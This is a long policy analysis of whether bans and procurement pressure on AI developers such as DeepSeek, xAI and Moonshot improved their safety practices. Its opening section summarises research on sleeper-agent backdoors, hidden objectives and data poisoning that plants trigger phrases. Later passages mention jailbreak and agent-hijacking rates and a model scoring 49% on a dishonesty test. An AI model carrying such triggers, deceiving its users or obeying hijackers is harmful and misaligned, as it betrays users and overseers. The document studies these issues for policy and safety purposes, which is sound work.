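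People who can see inside a model can sometimes find a hidden backdoor. Anthropic reported that its researchers could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave from a simple measurement of its internal activity. But they had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what kind to look for, and they cautioned that the method might not work on a real case. Microsoft's scanner for poisoned models detects only some kinds of backdoor.

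In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret goal. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the goal, and the team that could only ask it questions did not. A buyer of DeepSeek's weights has more access than the fourth team but less than the other three, because DeepSeek doesn't publish its training data. The result gives some support to GSA's decision to treat fully open models more leniently than open-weight ones.

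There may never be a test that can rule out backdoors in every model. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the weights doesn't help. The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of chatbots.

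If buyers can't inspect a product for a danger, they can reasonably consider who made it and who could put pressure on the maker. This is the best argument for treating national origin as a safety ground, and it holds even if the product scores well on a misuse test. Its weight depends on the use, so it is a serious consideration for software that runs a missile but a weak one for a tool that tidies meeting notes.

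Choosing a model by national origin doesn't fully protect against hidden triggers either. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish at a chosen phrase, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. An outsider could try to plant such documents on web pages that an American developer later uses for training. There is apparently no public case of a Chinese developer deliberately planting a trigger in a released model. Planting one in open weights would be risky because anyone can study them for years, whereas a hosted service could briefly behave differently for a single customer.

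### Whether test results changed any ban

One government did cite a test of model safety. In *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025), Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, listed Cisco's 100% jailbreak result among his reasons for banning DeepSeek's apps from state devices in February 2025. He also cited the China Mobile code, unencrypted data from the iPhone app and the exposed database. His 2022 order had banned TikTok and WeChat for reasons other than a failed jailbreak test, and the 2025 order extends that approach to DeepSeek.

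The jailbreak result is a poor justification for the ban. Youngkin wrote that people could exploit the weakness "to generate malicious content", but keeping DeepSeek off state employees' phones doesn't stop a criminal from doing that on his own computer. The order doesn't cover Llama, which did almost as badly in the same comparison, and it sets no jailbreak rate at which DeepSeek could return.

Most of the other device bans came before CAISI's evaluation in September 2025, so officials can't have relied on it. Congress passed its Pentagon ban in December 2025, after both CAISI and CrowdStrike had published their findings, but defined the prohibited AI by its developer's ownership and location. Mullin's letter, which Johnson dates to June 26, 2026, and other accounts to July 24, came at least eight months after CAISI's results. The letter's reported reasons include flaws in the iPhone app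 but not the hijacking or jailbreak figures.

Results for other Chinese models did not lead to matching changes either. On July 23, 2026, British and American testers published a poor finding on the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3. By most accounts, the DHS order issued the next day named DeepSeek but not Moonshot. An order takes months to prepare, so DHS could not have reacted overnight, but it had still not announced one against Moonshot by October, when the DeepSeek order became public. Z.ai received no exemption from the Pentagon ban, even though its GLM-5.2 model had done well against hijackers.

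Safety tests could affect what American agencies buy. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps GSA evaluate AI at the point of purchase for USAi, the shared platform that GSA's own testers had wanted to keep Grok 4 off. If GSA applied one standard to every model there, a Chinese or American developer could fail for the same reason. But DeepSeek can't enter while the DHS order stands, so for now GSA could apply that standard only to developers that haven't been excluded for their national origin.

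### The lifting test across the main measures

The table lists the change most likely to end each measure. Where the buyer or official has not published a condition for ending it, the entry is an inference from their stated reasons.

| Measure | What would probably have to change | Would better safeguards be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Company blocks on DeepSeek | Data handling, and for some companies Chinese jurisdiction | No |
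| Texas device ban | Data handling and ownership | No |
| New York device ban | Data handling, ownership and political censorship | No |
| Virginia device ban | Data handling, ownership and perhaps jailbreak resistance | No |
| Czech government ban | Data handling and Chinese jurisdiction | No, but officials may run the models locally |
| DHS order on DeepSeek | Ownership, data handling and security | No |
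| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek and similar developers | Ownership or location | No |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Ties to China's military or state programmes | No |
| South Korean suspension of DeepSeek's app | Data handling, which DeepSeek changed | No |
| Berlin notice against DeepSeek's app | Transfers of data to China | No |
| Pentagon exclusion of Anthropic | The contract's limits on use | No |
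| Insurers' exclusions for generative AI | Nothing a developer controls | No |
| Apple's threat to remove Grok | Safeguards against sexualised images | Yes |
| Microsoft's delay of Grok 4 | Safeguards, though Microsoft accepted a model it still called "less aligned" | Yes |

The test can't cleanly separate safety from data handling when an agent is easy to hijack. If a hijacked agent sends a customer's file to a stranger, a weakness in the model has caused a data leak. An official who bans the agent for "data security" might drop the ban if DeepSeek made the model harder to hijack, or might be concerned only about servers in China.

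Hidden triggers tie safety to origin in the same way. A trigger is a fault in the model, but a developer can't prove that its model has none, so the practical remedy may be a different owner or a different country. Even after a sale, the old weights would remain suspect because the previous owner trained them. DeepSeek could offer its training data for inspection, which would help somewhat but expose trade secrets.

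CrowdStrike's result raises all of these issues except the data question. Political words in a prompt trigger insecure code, which is a safety fault, and the likely cause is a Chinese legal requirement that DeepSeek can't ignore while it is based in Hangzhou. An American host could still retrain its own copy, as Microsoft and Perplexity did to remove censorship from R1, but it would have to test separately whether the retraining also made the model's code secure.

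## Whether pressure has changed developers' conduct

Most of the measures against AI developers would stay in place even if the developers improved their safeguards. A developer might still improve its safeguards to win cautious customers or avoid another ban. A change in a developer's safeguards, testing or disclosure is good evidence that pressure worked if it follows a specific demand from a buyer or official, matches that demand, and is not better explained by a new law, bad publicity or technical progress.

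Suppose a bank announces in March that it will buy only agents that resist hijacking. One developer wants the contract, and another doesn't sell to banks. If the first developer's agents are much harder to hijack by June and the other's aren't, the bank's announcement probably caused the improvement. If both developers improve equally, better training methods are a more likely cause. Real cases rarely allow such a clear comparison, because several governments, companies and journalists usually press a developer at the same time.

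### Chinese models gained American customers after the bans

DeepSeek had few American users before the bans of early 2025, so its earlier use is not a useful baseline. The best public record of its use after the bans comes from the marketplace OpenRouter, which counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

In the first half of 2025, American companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, according to CNBC figures cited by Park. The share was at least 30% every week from February 8, 2026, and had peaked at 46% by early July. Fortune (2026) gives a record 58% for mid-July, and Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* mentions a brief rise to 63%. The figures don't match exactly, perhaps because they are based on different definitions of an American company, but they all show a steep rise. Wallstreetcn also reports that DeepSeek had become American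 companies' most popular choice.

Worldwide use of Chinese models also grew. Chinese open-weight models had 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their 2025 peak, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. In the week ending November 22, 2026, six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and together they processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens (53%). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* reports that two DeepSeek models had ranked first and second for five straight weeks, including the week in October when DHS published its order against the company. The order binds only civilian agencies and their suppliers, so OpenRouter's figures would show little of its direct effect, but it evidently did not alarm other customers.

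The main reason for the growth is price. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.00. At those prices, a company would pay $140,000 to process a trillion input tokens with V4 Flash and $5 million with GPT-5.5. About 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way by June 2026, according to research by the bank UBS cited in 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Many now send simple tasks to cheap models, including Chinese ones, and keep the expensive models for hard problems.

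### What the token counts leave out

Tokens are a poor measure of a developer's income. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November 2026, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). DeepSeek may also receive nothing when another company hosts its model.

A few heavy users can also dominate the token count. Software agents sent 79% of the tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Agents reread their earlier work at each step, so their average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. One firm with many coding agents could send more tokens than thousands of people who use a chatbot at work.

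OpenRouter also attracts customers who like to compare models and switch often. A hospital that buys ChatGPT directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, open-weight models from all countries handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙. The Chinese share there must have been smaller.

The growth is compatible with the company blocks of 2025, because many hosts on OpenRouter run DeepSeek's weights outside China. An employer can block the app and still let its programmers use the model through these hosts. Customers therefore solved the data problem without DeepSeek having to change its conduct.

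### Grok, Kimi and MiniMax

Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week of December 1, 2025, with about 12% of tokens (652 billion of 5.4 trillion). That was five months after Grok's antisemitic posts, so the scandal had not kept developers away. In the week to December 7, 2026, no Grok model was among the ten most used, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

Grok fell in the rankings after the scandal over sexualised images in January, but competition explains the fall better. Most of the models that overtook it were cheap open-weight ones, and customers were mainly buying text for agents. Grok's traffic may even have grown. The model in tenth place processed 3.72 trillion tokens, so a Grok model could have processed several times the previous year's 652 billion and still missed the top ten.

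The same rankings allow a rough check on whether customers prefer safer models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash are both Chinese, but in Arena's tests MiniMax's model complied with dangerous requests about five times as often as Kimi. Customers used the two almost equally over the thirty days to December 7, with 18.5 trillion tokens for Kimi and 18.3 trillion for MiniMax. This doesn't prove that customers are indifferent to safety, because the models also differ in price and ability. Arena also published its results only in December, so most customers had chosen a model without seeing them. If public tests matter to customers, Kimi's usage should rise relative to MiniMax's in 2027.

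### Usage in other countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that in the second half of 2025 DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In Africa, people used DeepSeek two to four times as much as in other regions. Its share was low in North America and Europe.

DeepSeek therefore did worst where governments had restricted it most, but those are also places where ChatGPT is easy to get. American AI services are restricted or unavailable in several of the countries where DeepSeek did best. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and ClickOrlando (2026) reports that it was often the default on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. South Korea had suspended downloads of the app for ten weeks, but Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's minimal use there to established competitors. Israel had similarly low use. Microsoft's estimates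 rely on data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, and Microsoft both competes with DeepSeek and sells DeepSeek's models.

Researchers' choices of model show a similar divide. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) used software to search 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, an estimated 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no known link to China. About twice as many papers in the latter group, 18.5%, used other open-weight models.

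The bans don't explain the differences between Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen was the only model family in 22% of these papers, DeepSeek in 3% and Kimi in 0.1%. *The ATOM Report* (2026) credits Qwen's lead in downloads to its many sizes, while DeepSeek leads among the largest models, which few university departments can run. From May 2025 to March 2026, at least 40% of the modified models uploaded to Hugging Face were based on Qwen. Chinese models made up 41% of all downloads from the site by spring 2026, according to 龙. But download counts include automatic and repeated downloads, and a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

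Nobody can know how fast use of Chinese models would have grown without the bans. Their developers may have lost government users and some cautious companies, especially in the United States and its allies. But DeepSeek and Alibaba gained far more usage than they can have lost, so neither had an urgent commercial reason to meet the demands behind the bans.

### xAI's safety documents

xAI has published four versions of its safety framework, and they show fairly clearly what prompted each change.

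In May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. xAI (2025) published a draft that month, but it applied only to future models. xAI promised an update within three months and released it in August, about three months late. The summit promise was apparently enough to get a draft from xAI, but Z.ai, then called Zhipu, made the same promise and still had no framework in July 2026.

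xAI (2025) published the final framework on August 20, together with a model card describing safety tests of Grok 4. Grok had praised Hitler the day before that model's launch. In the six weeks since the launch, safety researchers at competing companies had criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card, Microsoft had begun testing the model, and GSA had left xAI off its list of suppliers. xAI had good commercial reasons to look more responsible. But it had also promised the document long before the scandal, so the buyers' share of the credit is impossible to work out.

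The next version of xAI's framework has a much clearer cause, California's SB 53. The law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires certain developers to publish a safety framework and to post a report before releasing a new model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. xAI (2025) updated its framework on December 30 and stated in the introduction that it complied with the law.

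xAI (2026) replaced this version on June 30, 2026, about a month before the European Commission was due to gain powers to fine developers under the AI Act. The new framework takes its list of dangers and much of its wording from the EU's code of practice. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law or code behind it | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
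| Limit on dangerous answers | Under 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | "Risk tiers" and safety margins, with no number in the section on accepting risk |
| Limit on dishonesty | Under 1 in 2 on a test called MASK | No number in the section on accepting risk |
| Help with hacking | Basic refusals only | Refusal training, filters and monitoring |
| Who might steal the model | Criminals and others outside governments | Also insiders and state-sponsored attackers |

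Some of these changes are improvements. In December, xAI relied on basic refusals to guard against hacking because outside testers had found its models less skilled than a human professional. By June, it said that leading models had strong hacking abilities, and it had added further defences. Technical progress gave it a reason to add them, and the EU code also requires signatories to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

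xAI replaced its numerical limits on dangerous and dishonest answers with "risk tiers". The old limit for dishonesty, 1 in 2, was already very loose. The test puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its answer with the one it gives when asked neutrally. The November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1 reported a rate of 49% for the reasoning version, just under the limit. But outsiders could at least check a number, whereas they can't tell from the risk tiers when xAI would have to delay a model.

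Government buyers may have influenced one part of the June framework. xAI wrote that it took its security standards from NIST 800-171, a federal standard for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The standard covers files and servers, not the model's behaviour. A developer that sells to the Pentagon has an obvious reason to follow it, but the EU code also requires protection against theft, so federal contracts are not the only possible cause.

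Customers can also weaken safeguards. In December xAI allowed itself to lift its strictest refusals for some "large enterprise customers under contract" whose purposes it trusted. This may be sensible for a laboratory that needs answers about viruses, but it also lets valuable customers ask for fewer restrictions.

### xAI's staff and test results

Reports on staffing show no sign that xAI expanded its safety work in response to pressure. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's safety team, including its head of product safety, had announced they were leaving. They gave no reasons. In June a former engineer sued, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The lawsuit gives only his side, and he now runs an AI safety think tank.

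The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that in November the company laid off about 60 people, most of the team that worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and video. The cuts don't appear to have targeted safety staff, but the remaining employees still have to deal with the sexualised images that users make.

xAI's results haven't clearly improved along with its documents. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the summer 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute. Later Grok models also did badly in Microsoft's and Gray Swan's tests. The restrictions on images of real people remain the best example of xAI changing its product under pressure, and Apple was only one of several forces behind them.

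### What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists 12 developers that have published such policies. The list includes xAI but no Chinese developers. Chinese developers have made other commitments and published some tests, though the timing rarely suggests that foreign bans prompted them.

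In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models by attacking them. The first device bans on DeepSeek came a month later, so the bans can't have prompted these commitments.

DeepSeek's most important disclosure came in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a paper on R1. In a report on AI adoption, Microsoft called DeepSeek's openness to outside scrutiny "an unusually transparent move for an emerging AI player." DeepSeek reported that R1's own safety was moderate, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that its service was safer because it added filters. DeepSeek also added a section on safety after the journal's referees asked for more information. This change closely matched a specific request, which makes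 it better evidence of effective pressure than most. But the pressure came from scientists whose approval DeepSeek wanted, and no customer or government had required publication.

The disclosure did not become a habit, since Microsoft received no information about safety techniques for the later V3.2.

Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 compares the model's resistance to attacks with that of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. Few governments had taken an interest in Moonshot by then. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that check prompts and answers for dangerous content. These are useful to anyone who hosts a model, including Chinese companies that have to satisfy their own government.

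Moonshot may be a more recent case of a developer responding to criticism. British and American testers criticised Kimi K3's safeguards in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did well in Arena's tests that December. But the two results don't show that the newer model is safer, because the July testers examined hacking tasks and Arena used a broad set of dangerous requests.

### China's own rules

China's rules for chatbots are more specific than any American purchasing rule. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet the government's content and security requirements. Under a technical standard from February 2024, they need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it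 should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

A Chinese developer that fails to meet China's rules may be unable to offer its chatbot at home, which is a much greater threat than losing American civil servants as users. The rules therefore explain better than foreign bans why Chinese developers test their models and build filters. They also explain some of what foreign buyers dislike, since the first group of risks they list concerns opposition to "socialist core values".

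The standard applies to services for the Chinese public, so a developer can meet it by filtering its own chatbot and still release weights that comply with most jailbroken requests. This fits DeepSeek's statement in *Nature* that its service was safer than the bare model.

### Judging the links

| Change | What came before it | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' safety commitments, December 2024 | Chinese regulation, the Seoul summit | Chinese policy, since the bans came later |
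| xAI's draft framework, February 2025 | Promise in Seoul | The promise |
| DeepSeek's privacy changes in South Korea, April 2025 | Inquiry and suspended downloads | The Korean regulator |
| xAI's final framework and Grok 4 model card, August 2025 | Missed deadline, antisemitic posts, Microsoft's tests, GSA's hesitation | Several at once |
| DeepSeek's published safety tests, September 2025 | Device bans, referees' questions | The referees |
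| xAI's revised framework, December 2025 | California's SB 53 | The law |
| xAI's image restrictions, January 2026 | National blocks, investigations, Apple's threat | Several at once |
| xAI's revised framework, June 2026 | EU code and AI Act, federal contracts | Mainly the EU rules |

Pressure from ordinary customers may have changed developers' conduct without leaving a public record. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better in 2026 than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. In the meantime, agents had come to account for most of OpenRouter's traffic, and a company that uses an agent suffers the damage itself if the agent obeys an attacker. Z.ai therefore had a commercial reason to fix this weakness. It had less reason to stop the model from helping users attack others, and its safeguards against that remained uneven. One would expect this pattern if customers were applying pressure, but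 better training methods could also have produced it, and Z.ai has not publicly tied the improvement to customers' demands.

The US government has also put pressure on Chinese developers over issues other than safety. In July 2026 it wanted to restrict American companies' use of Chinese models, according to CNBC reporting summarised in Engadget's *The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions on developers that steal from American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a clampdown in November on the chips and copied model answers that these companies depend on. Chinese developers would probably spend money on finding chips before hiring a safety team.

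### Side effects

Pressure can also make developers' conduct worse or harder to see. DeepSeek succeeded in Russia, Cuba and Africa, but this does not show that it sought out countries with weaker requirements. Its app was free everywhere, and it did well in several of these places because American companies were absent. Bans on DeepSeek may have made such markets relatively more important to it, but there is no evidence that it changed its safeguards to suit them.

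Developers might also release weights so that app stores, cloud hosts and officials can't cut them off. DeepSeek released R1's weights on January 20, 2025, before the first ban, and Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023, so the bans didn't cause either decision. They may have given developers more reason to keep releasing weights, because DeepSeek's open-weight models kept spreading through American hosts while governments blocked its app.

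Hidden origins are a more serious concern for buyers. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor acknowledged this after users noticed, and called the omission a mistake. It had paid for authorized access through an American host, so it had no obvious legal reason to hide the model's source. It may have worried about how customers would react to a Chinese model, or it may have wanted to present the product as its own, as companies often do.

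OpenRouter also offers models from developers that don't give their names. In early December 2026, customers sent 686 billion tokens to Tinsel Alpha, whose author appears only as "stealth". Developers often use such listings to test a model before launch, as OpenAI did with an early version of GPT-4.1 in 2025, so the practice isn't mainly a way around bans. But a contractor that must keep DeepSeek out of its products can't safely use a model of unknown origin, and a buyer who cares about safety can't look up the developer's record.

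Published frameworks can also give buyers false confidence. A corporate buyer who asks whether xAI has a safety framework will truthfully be told yes, but may never learn that one version allowed a model to be dishonest in almost half its answers on a test. Buyers whose questionnaires cover only whether a framework exists reward developers for publishing one, regardless of what it says.

### Lessons from Huawei and green buildings

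Western governments pressed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, for a decade, and Britain measured the results. From 2010, a centre in Banbury tested Huawei's products under British government supervision. After the centre found serious weaknesses, Huawei promised in late 2018 to spend $2 billion on better software engineering. The centre's oversight board reported no material progress in 2019 and no overall improvement in 2020 over the previous year.

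In July 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply, which left British officials unsure that they could keep checking its products. Britain would probably have imposed the ban even if Huawei's software programme had succeeded. The case suggests that detailed tests can get a developer to promise money without quickly making its product safer, and that other political events may decide the outcome before the product improves.

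Removing the equipment was also slow and expensive. In the United States, small phone companies needed nearly $5 billion to do it, and Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion. AI buyers can often change models within days, so a ban on a model should be cheaper to obey. It is also easier to get around, because software can be downloaded. eWeek notes that the tools that worked against Chinese hardware don't apply as easily to software.

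Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, much more than losing a few Western phone networks as customers would explain. Chip restrictions had badly damaged its phone business, and it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. By 2024 its revenue had almost recovered. Chinese AI developers may likewise fear chip restrictions more than the loss of Western government customers.

Public purchasing of buildings offers a more encouraging case. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found in 2014 that when Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private environmental standard, private developers in those cities also began to use it more than developers in similar cities without such a rule. Local architects and other suppliers had invested in learning the standard, which made it easier for others to adopt.

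Government AI buyers could have a similar effect if their orders paid for tests and filters that private companies then used. But the cities could cite an existing standard with a clear pass mark, and their suppliers knew that meeting it would win the work. American agencies have set no pass mark for model safety. The closest equivalent would be a maximum hijacking rate in GSA's orders, which would give developers a target and which banks could copy into their own contracts.
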